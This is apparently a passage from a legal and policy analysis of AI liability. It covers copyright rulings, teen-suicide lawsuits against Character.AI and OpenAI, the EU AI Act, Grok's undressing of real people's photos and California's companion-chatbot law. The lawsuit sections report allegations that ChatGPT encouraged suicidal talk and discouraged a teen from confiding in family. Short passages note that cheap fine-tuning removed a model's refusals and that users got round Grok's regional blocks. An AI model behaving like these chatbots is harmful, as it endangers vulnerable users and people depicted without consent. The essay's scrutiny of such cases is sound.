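In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects songwriters' royalties showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich held that the models' weights contained copies of the lyrics, even though weights are only numbers. It found that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies, because the exception permits copying for analysis, not lasting storage in a model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and the users' prompts were simple. The judgment was open to appeal.

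One week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" of its photographs into the UK in the form of Stable Diffusion's weights. The judge ruled that a model that doesn't store the photographs is not a copy of them, even if training it involved copying. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

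Getty had also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs, partly because Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced them. This safeguard outside the weights gave Getty what it could have won on that claim. Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of the model sometimes added Getty's watermarks to new pictures. For the oldest versions, the judge held Stability liable only when people used the model through Stability's own app and API, not when they used copies that others had published for download. The same weights therefore had different legal consequences depending on how people accessed them.

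In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal case in California, authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, an American defence that permits some copying without consent. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised much of the books. But the authors didn't claim that Claude had given users an infringing copy, and Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup compared this software to the limits Google Books puts on how much of a book anyone can read. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

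| Case | What the court examined | Would an output filter help? |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA* (Munich) | Weights and answers | Only with the claim about answers |
| *Getty* (London) | Mainly weights | Blocking prompts helped end the claim about outputs |
| *Bartz* (California) | Training, and what users received | Yes; it supported the ruling that training was fair use |

*The last column applies each court's reasoning to a filter that stops copied text or images from reaching users.*

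The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because the courts had different evidence and applied different statutes. GEMA could show ChatGPT reciting the lyrics, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs. The Munich court might well have ruled for Stability on the London evidence, and an English judge might not have ruled for OpenAI if shown a model reciting whole songs.

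The Munich and California rulings are harder to reconcile. Suppose a model has memorised a song, and its developer offers it both in an app that perfectly filters out copied lyrics and as a download without the filter. On the Munich court's reasoning, the developer has a legal problem with both products, because the filter leaves the copy in the weights. On Alsup's reasoning, the developer has a strong defence for the app and a weaker one for the download.

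Ohm argues that US judges and regulators who want to change what a model does should usually focus on fine-tuning, partly because it is more precise than pretraining. The Munich ruling gives developers a reason to act before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can train a model not to output a song without removing the song from its weights. A developer worried about German law therefore has to delete duplicates from the training data or get a licence.

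In *Bartz*, the filter didn't protect Anthropic from a separate claim that it had kept millions of pirated books in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, and the court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Because of the settlement, an appeals court will probably never rule in *Bartz* on whether Alsup was right about the filter.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

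Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented personalities. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on the underlying technology.

Most of the alleged defects were in the product around the model. Garcia alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, had no adequate way to report problems, and gave users no way to exclude indecent content. She also objected to the characters' human mannerisms, which could come from the model, its instructions or both. An adult using the same model to summarise documents would have had few of these problems.

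Character Technologies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what the characters said. In May 2025 Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also held that, under product liability law, the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

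Google argued that it hadn't made the app. Under US product liability law, the maker of a component is usually liable for an injury only if the component itself was defective or the maker was substantially involved in building it into the final product. Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google was involved in this way. She also let Garcia pursue an aiding and abetting claim against Google, since the complaint alleged that Google knew about the dangers from its internal research.

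If other judges follow this reasoning, a developer that only sells API access will be harder to sue over a customer's companion app than one that helped design the app. This division makes sense when the danger comes from something the customer left out, such as an age check. It protects the developer less if the model itself tends to encourage suicidal users, because that would be a defect in the component it supplied.

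The order decided only which claims could go ahead, and no jury heard them. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Character Technologies had already barred people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in state court in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, only that a defect in its product caused the harm. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product, so it can't blame a separate supplier.

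The family points to what ChatGPT said and to what the product failed to do. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept asking follow-up questions. OpenAI's systems flagged self-harm in his messages, and the number of flags rose tenfold, but ChatGPT never ended the conversation. The centre advised the family's lawyers, so this is one side's account.

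The complaint also says that OpenAI had the technology to stop such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. This is a strong argument that a block was technically possible, but a weaker argument that it would have been the right response, since refusing to answer can also do harm. A better design might have brought in another person, for example by alerting his parents.

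OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing its safeguards. In *Cox*, the provider's rules and warnings helped to show that it didn't want customers to infringe. Such rules and warnings probably count for less in a California product liability case, where misuse is a complete defence only if it was so unusual that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a teenager talking about suicide, because it had built a detector for such messages.

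In January 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a request to coordinate *Raine* with cases filed in San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. The judge agreed and put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex counts 12 lawsuits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. By July there were about two dozen, some also against Microsoft. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could take years.

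### Other victims and other claims

Some of the suits concern people harmed by a ChatGPT user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A case in California state court is over whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and one in federal court in San Francisco is over whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state case, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

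A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Stronger monitoring makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have known a user's plans.

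A California court has also intervened in the account layer. A woman said that her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Such an order is quick and affects nobody else's use of the model, but it works only for a hosted product.

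On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, including to parents. The states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and say that some of its guardrails are easy to get round. Marketing created liability in *Grokster* because it promoted an unlawful use, whereas the states say OpenAI's marketing promised more safety than the product delivered. OpenAI could reduce this kind of risk by describing its safeguards more accurately, without changing the model.

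### How design changes the legal risk

US law has a further defence that depends on how a product produces its text. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else, which is the main reason people can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines how far Section 230 might protect different AI product designs.

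| Design | Why Section 230 might or might not apply | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes existing web pages word for word | Somebody else wrote the text, as with search results | Strongest |
| Finds web pages and rewrites them | Part of the answer may appear in none of the sources | Uncertain |
| Base model writing freely | The model generates new text | Unlikely, except perhaps for copied passages |
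| Model trained on answers the company commissioned | The company has helped to shape the message | Arguably weaker still |

*Based on Henderson and colleagues' analysis of US law.*

Google once answered a search about what to do when someone has a seizure by showing a medical page's list of things not to do. Every word came from the page, but Google's presentation reversed the meaning, and Henderson and colleagues doubt that Section 230 would cover that. They think Section 230 probably does protect a site that only hosts other people's models, but perhaps not the models' creators.

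This ranking gives developers some bad incentives. A product that copies a web page encouraging suicide might be immune, while one trained to avoid such material might not be. Copyright law creates the opposite incentive, because long quotations make a fair use defence harder, so developers can't eliminate both risks by choosing between quoting and rewriting.

No US appeals court had decided whether Section 230 covers chatbots when Henderson and colleagues wrote, and Character Technologies didn't rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. The law on recommendations has since become less favourable to companies in at least one region. Henderson and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania ruling that Section 230 protected TikTok after a child died attempting a challenge seen on the app. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia revived part of that case, holding that TikTok's recommendations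 were its own speech.

If Section 230 doesn't apply, the injured person must still prove a claim, and many US claims about speech require proof of the defendant's state of mind. A public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A model has no state of mind, and its developer rarely knows about a particular false sentence before someone complains. Henderson and colleagues therefore expected AI companies to escape most defamation claims by public figures and most claims of aiding a crime. They thought someone who fine-tuned a model to do harm would be easier to hold liable, because the purpose of the training could help prove intent.

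They also wrote that US courts had not applied product liability law to pure speech. *Garcia* is consistent with this, since Conway limited the product claims to the app's design. This helps explain why lawyers for injured families focus on age checks, flags and escalation, even when the chatbot's words upset the family most.

### Does a safeguard count against its maker?

Henderson and colleagues also pointed out that when a company trains a model not to give a certain kind of harmful answer, it creates evidence that it knew the model could give one. A company that never looked could plead ignorance. They worried that this would discourage companies from using human feedback in training. But they noted that safeguards can also show reasonable care, and so protect a company from a negligence claim.

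A simple calculation shows when the worry is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unmonitored product contributes to 100 injuries a year and each victim has a 10% chance of winning in court, so the company loses about 10 cases. Suppose also that monitoring produces records that raise that chance to 30%.

| What the company does | Injuries | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 10 |
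| Monitors but does nothing | 100 | 30 |
| Monitors and prevents half | 50 | 15 |
| Monitors and prevents four-fifths | 20 | 6 |

The third row is the troubling one, because the company prevents 50 injuries but loses more cases than if it had done nothing. If monitoring triples a victim's chance of winning, it has to prevent more than two-thirds of injuries to reduce the number of cases the company loses.

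The decided cases mostly suggest that safeguards do not make victims more likely to win. Warnings and suspensions helped Cox, a filter helped Anthropic, and blocked prompts helped to end a claim against Stability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued after a journalist received ChatGPT output falsely stating that the host had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI, relying partly on its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and on its efforts to reduce them. She rejected the argument that knowing about mistakes in general made OpenAI negligent. Henderson and colleagues had doubted that disclaimers would usually work, but they made an exception for a reader who knows that the statement isn't factual, and the journalist in *Walters* had not believed the output.

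The injury cases support the worry more strongly. Google's internal research helped keep the company in the *Garcia* lawsuit, and the allegation that Adam Raine's messages were flagged is among the most damaging against OpenAI. In both cases, the plaintiffs allege that the company knew about a danger and did too little, as in the second row of the table. The legal risk is greatest for a company that detects a problem and ignores it. Refusing to look for problems is also risky, because a jury can treat the failure to test a product used by children as negligence, and ignorance of a defect is generally no defence to a strict liability claim.

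The same goes for the argument that OpenAI's copyright blocks prove it could have blocked conversations about self-harm. OpenAI would have gained little by not building the copyright blocks, since the family could have pointed to a competitor's filter to show that such a block was possible.

Companies may also fear that improving a product after an injury will look like an admission. US federal courts generally don't allow later improvements as evidence that a product was defective. California state courts have a similar rule for negligence, but the state's supreme court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. So the Raine family's lawyers might be able to tell a jury about OpenAI's October 2025 update, which improved ChatGPT's answers in conversations about suicide. In the federal case about Soelberg's death, the judge would normally exclude the same evidence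 if the estate offered it only to prove a defect.

Henderson and colleagues propose judging AI companies by what they did rather than what they knew. For defamation, they would drop the state-of-mind requirement and make a company liable only if it had not used standard practices to reduce false statements. This protection from liability is called a safe harbour. In the invented example, the company that prevents half the injuries would lose few or no cases, provided its monitoring met the standard.

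Such a scheme encourages safeguards only if companies without them can still lose in court, and *Cox* shows how it can fail. In 1998 the US Congress gave internet providers a safe harbour from copyright claims if they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. In Justice Sotomayor's view, the majority in *Cox* made that safe harbour obsolete, because even a provider that does nothing about infringement now faces no realistic risk of liability.

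## Regulation: duties on the model and duties on the product

Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, but regulators can impose duties earlier. They have to decide whether each duty falls on the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or the people who use the product. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to all three.

### Who has which duties in the EU

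A company that trains a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU is the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A model normally falls under these rules if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

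A company that builds a product on someone else's model is the provider of an AI system, even if it never changes the weights. The Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses the finished system in its work, such as a hospital. A person who uses a chatbot only for private purposes is not a deployer. A company that puts its own model into its own product has the provider duties for both the model and the system.

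Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025), a developer can't avoid the systemic-risk duties by arguing that its safeguards stop the model from posing a systemic risk. Safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce that risk. By this reasoning, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos belong in the same category, however much their filters differ. This classification seems right for dangers that would remain if a filter failed or someone stole the weights.

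A usage restriction can have more legal effect than a filter. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids any use of its model in the EU, and a company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on all the duties above.

The duties on a product depend mainly on its purpose. The Act bans some uses and classifies others as high-risk, including many in hiring, education and credit. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

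| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; fines possible since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must tell people they are AI; users of AI must label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification"; older generative systems must add machine-readable marks to what they produce |
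| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

*Main dates of the AI Act after the Digital Omnibus.*

### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A customer who can't find out or estimate the original amount should use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

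A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If someone fine-tunes all of a model's weights, N stays the same, so the limit is about a third of the original amount of training text. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A bank fine-tunes it on 100,000 old loan files of 600 tokens each, or 60 million tokens. The bank would need 100,000 times as much text to cross the limit. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach it at present.

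This criterion can miss important changes because it measures how much training someone did, and in 2023 less than a dollar's worth was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The Commission leaves some room for such cases by calling the criterion indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, interprets the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case assessment. But the FAQ presents the one-third limit as the rule itself. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

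Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, infers that the original provider is still responsible for a model when a customer's changes fall below the limit, unless the customer puts the modified model on the market under its own name. This is hard on a developer that publishes its weights, because it can't see what others do with them. But it also gives that developer a reason to test how easily people can remove the safeguards before it publishes. A much lower limit would make thousands of small firms and hobbyists write documentation for models they barely changed. A customer that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and new training data.

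### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose the bank in the example uses its fine-tuned model to help decide who gets a loan. The Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The developer remains the provider of the model, since the bank's fine-tuning is far below the compute limit. But the bank has built a high-risk system and put it into service under its own name, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer.

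| Who | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the model | Document the model and explain its limits to the bank; assess and reduce any systemic risk |
| Bank, when it builds the system | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the training data, test and document the system, make human oversight possible, confirm that it meets the rules before use, monitor it afterwards |
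| Bank, when it decides on loans | Deployer | Have competent staff oversee the system, keep logs, tell applicants about it, assess its effect on their fundamental rights |

The developer couldn't do the bank's part of this work, because only the bank has its old loan files. If past loan officers turned down too many people from one district, a model trained on those files will learn to do the same. The Omnibus lets the bank process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to check for this bias if no other data would do and strict safeguards are in place.

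The bank may also find a fault that came with the model, such as lower scores for foreign-sounding names, and then need the developer's help. The Act therefore requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the bank will get. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

If the bank had instead bought a finished office assistant and turned it into a credit scorer, the bank would take over as the system's provider, and the seller would have to supply documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing. The seller would not have to provide this help if it had clearly specified, for example in its terms, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, but the bank would still have the same duties.

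The Commission alone would supervise the model, and a national authority, normally the one that already regulates banks, would supervise the scoring system. The bank's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. If the bank launches the system before that date, the duties don't apply until it significantly changes the system's design. A bank that launches in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties, perhaps for years, while a rival that launches a month later would have them from the first day.

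### Grok's image editor

A credit scorer has one purpose and a known owner. Grok, which millions of people could use for almost anything, gave regulators a harder case in late 2025 and early 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how X users needed only a few words to get the chatbot to alter photographs of real people. They used it to undress women and children in the photographs and put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results on X.

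The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 and applied that proportion to a total of 4.6 million images.

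With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% share by less than one percentage point. Differences in method explain more of the gap between the two estimates than chance does. The campaign group also counted men and children, and the newspaper chose a cautious method. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

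Neither count is an estimate of unlawful images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group used an AI tool to classify the images and didn't look at the prompts. The group therefore couldn't distinguish altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist.

X and xAI added restrictions one at a time.

| January 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
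|---|---|---|
| First days | X warned that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it | Grok still made the images |
| 9 January | Only paying users could have Grok edit existing images on X | Paying users could continue, and editing stayed free in the separate Grok app |
| 14 January | X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people, and announced blocks on images of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where these are illegal | The separate app, and images already made |

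The warning was a usage policy, so it could only lower q, the number of requests, by deterring people. Limiting access to paying users also lowers q, and a payment record makes a user easier to identify, but the limit doesn't change what Grok does with a request. Engadget concluded that the limit had turned the problem into a premium feature. Only the restrictions of 14 January were meant to change how Grok responds.

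A regional block works only if the company knows where the user is, and people can get around a block on one service if another of the company's services allows the same thing. In the days after 14 January, reporters for the Guardian could still use the separate Grok app to strip people in photographs down to bikinis and post the results on X. Posting an image there gives it an audience, which increases the harm it does. To prevent that harm, X would have to check what people upload as well as what Grok makes on the site.

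The two counts cover the surge, so they can't show how much each restriction achieved. Public anger and the threat of prosecution were also growing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on explicit images that were still on Grok's platform. A filter that stops new images doesn't remove old ones, so a company also has to find and delete those.

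Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations early on. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is responsible for the British one. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case in October. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In December, Vergnolle still considered that investigation an open test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

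### The ban on "nudification"

Anger over Grok also led to a new ban, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and certain systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council and the Parliament added it during 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

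In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, one of the politicians who steered the law through Parliament called it an "outright ban" on nudification apps. The ban is outright for systems whose "intended purpose" is to make such material. It covers other systems only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the material and correct reported misuse.

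A model that could not draw a realistic naked body could satisfy this rule on its own, because the banned outcome would not be reproducible. This is the most dependable option for a developer that publishes weights. But it would also stop artists and medical illustrators from using the model for lawful nudes, and someone could restore the missing ability with a small downloadable add-on, like those people trained to depict particular women. Whether installing an add-on counts as a "significant technical modification" may become important, because installing one takes little skill.

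A good filter could also be enough for a hosted product, if the company fixes it when people find ways around it. The main difficulty is that a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. The filter must either block all realistic nudes of people who might be real, or rely on another part of the product to collect and check consent.

A usage policy alone would almost certainly not satisfy the rule, which requires technical measures. The lawmakers list usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection, so X's warning to users in early January could have been only part of an adequate defence. A policy that forbids nudes also does not protect a website with a button for removing clothes, because the design makes the site's purpose plain.

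The ban would not have covered everything that made people angry about Grok. For adults, it applies to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and lawmakers expressly excluded realistic images of partly nude people that show neither. Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis. A company could obey the ban and still let people humiliate a colleague with such an image, although other laws might apply. The ban on using such systems also applies only to deployers. A teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph for private amusement is not a deployer, so that case is left to criminal law.

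The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge a law, but the report shows that platforms like X and anonymous websites need different enforcement. X has offices, revenue and a lot to lose from a 7% fine, while an anonymous website may have none of these.

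Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only better enforcement of the old ones. For Grok on X, the Digital Services Act already required the company to deal with the risk, so the slow investigation was the larger problem. The Act's duties on very large platforms never applied to small nudification sites, so the new ban fills a gap there. The Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the AI Act against AI built into very large platforms. The Commission can therefore now use both laws against X, but delays at the Commission would slow enforcement of both.

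### A rule for one kind of service

California has taken a narrower approach to companion chatbots. Since 1 January 2026, its law SB 243 has placed duties on the operator, meaning whoever offers such a chatbot to people in the state. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, but not those used only for customer service.

An operator must have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

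An operator's duties under this law don't depend on how much computing was used to train the model. They are the same whether the operator trained a large model, rented one or downloaded a small one. A developer that only sells API access has no duties under it. This approach fits the complaints in *Garcia*, which were mostly about the app. It works less well if the fault is in a model that dozens of companion apps share, because each operator has to find and fix it separately.

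### Regulating models or uses

The best argument for regulating models is that there are few of them. Ansari describes a few large laboratories running a few very long computations, the results of which defined what AI could do. A regulator can find those laboratories, which know more about their models than any customer does. The regulator can also act before a model reaches thousands of products, or before its developer publishes the weights, which nobody can then withdraw.

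Suppose 1,000 products use the same model and each leads to one injury a year. A duty on the developer to fix the model might prevent half of the injuries across all the products. A duty on the product makers might prevent 90%, but only at the companies that comply, so it prevents more injuries overall only if more than about 56% of them do. Banks probably would comply, since they already have regulators and lawyers, but nudification sites probably wouldn't, and some small firms would lack the skill or access to comply.

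Critics reply that training no longer determines what a product can do. Ansari gives three reasons. A model can achieve more if it uses more computing on each answer, software that lets it use tools and remember earlier steps can turn a modest model into a powerful agent, and developers can compress strong abilities into models that run on ordinary computers. In one of Ansari's examples, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a simple design may need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each answer. The second model would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Ansari also finds that none of the EU, US and British thresholds he compares counts computing used after training.

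This is a serious objection to relying on thresholds, but a weaker one to placing duties on models at all. The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. Several researchers Ansari reviews defend thresholds as a first screen, followed by tests of what a model can do. Those tests still have to include the tools and computing that real products will use, or they will miss the abilities that worry the critics.

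The argument for regulating uses is that many harms depend on context. A model can keep someone from getting a home when a bank uses it to screen loan applicants, but not when it runs in a poetry app. A single set of rules for both uses would either burden the poetry app for no benefit or leave loan applicants unprotected. Developers also can't test for every use, since customers invent new ones after release.

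Supporters of model rules can answer that some dangers, such as detailed help with a weapon capable of mass killing, vary little with context. For those dangers, a duty on the developer makes more sense than thousands of duties on its customers. For credit scoring or nude images, where others have facts the developer lacks, a duty on the model can't replace one on the product.

Timing is a problem both for rules on models and for rules on uses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Rules on models risk entrenching ineffective measures because they often come before anyone knows how people will use the model. Rules on uses often come after the damage, as the nudification ban did. They can also come too early to be workable, which is why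 the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

Some researchers would also place duties on intermediaries, such as companies that rent out computing power. Ansari cites a proposal that these companies should verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. Extending this to everyday use of AI would be much harder. A company that trains a large model is an identifiable customer with a long-running job, but a service that answers requests may handle millions of small ones, many sent by software. Monitoring each request also intrudes far more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run.
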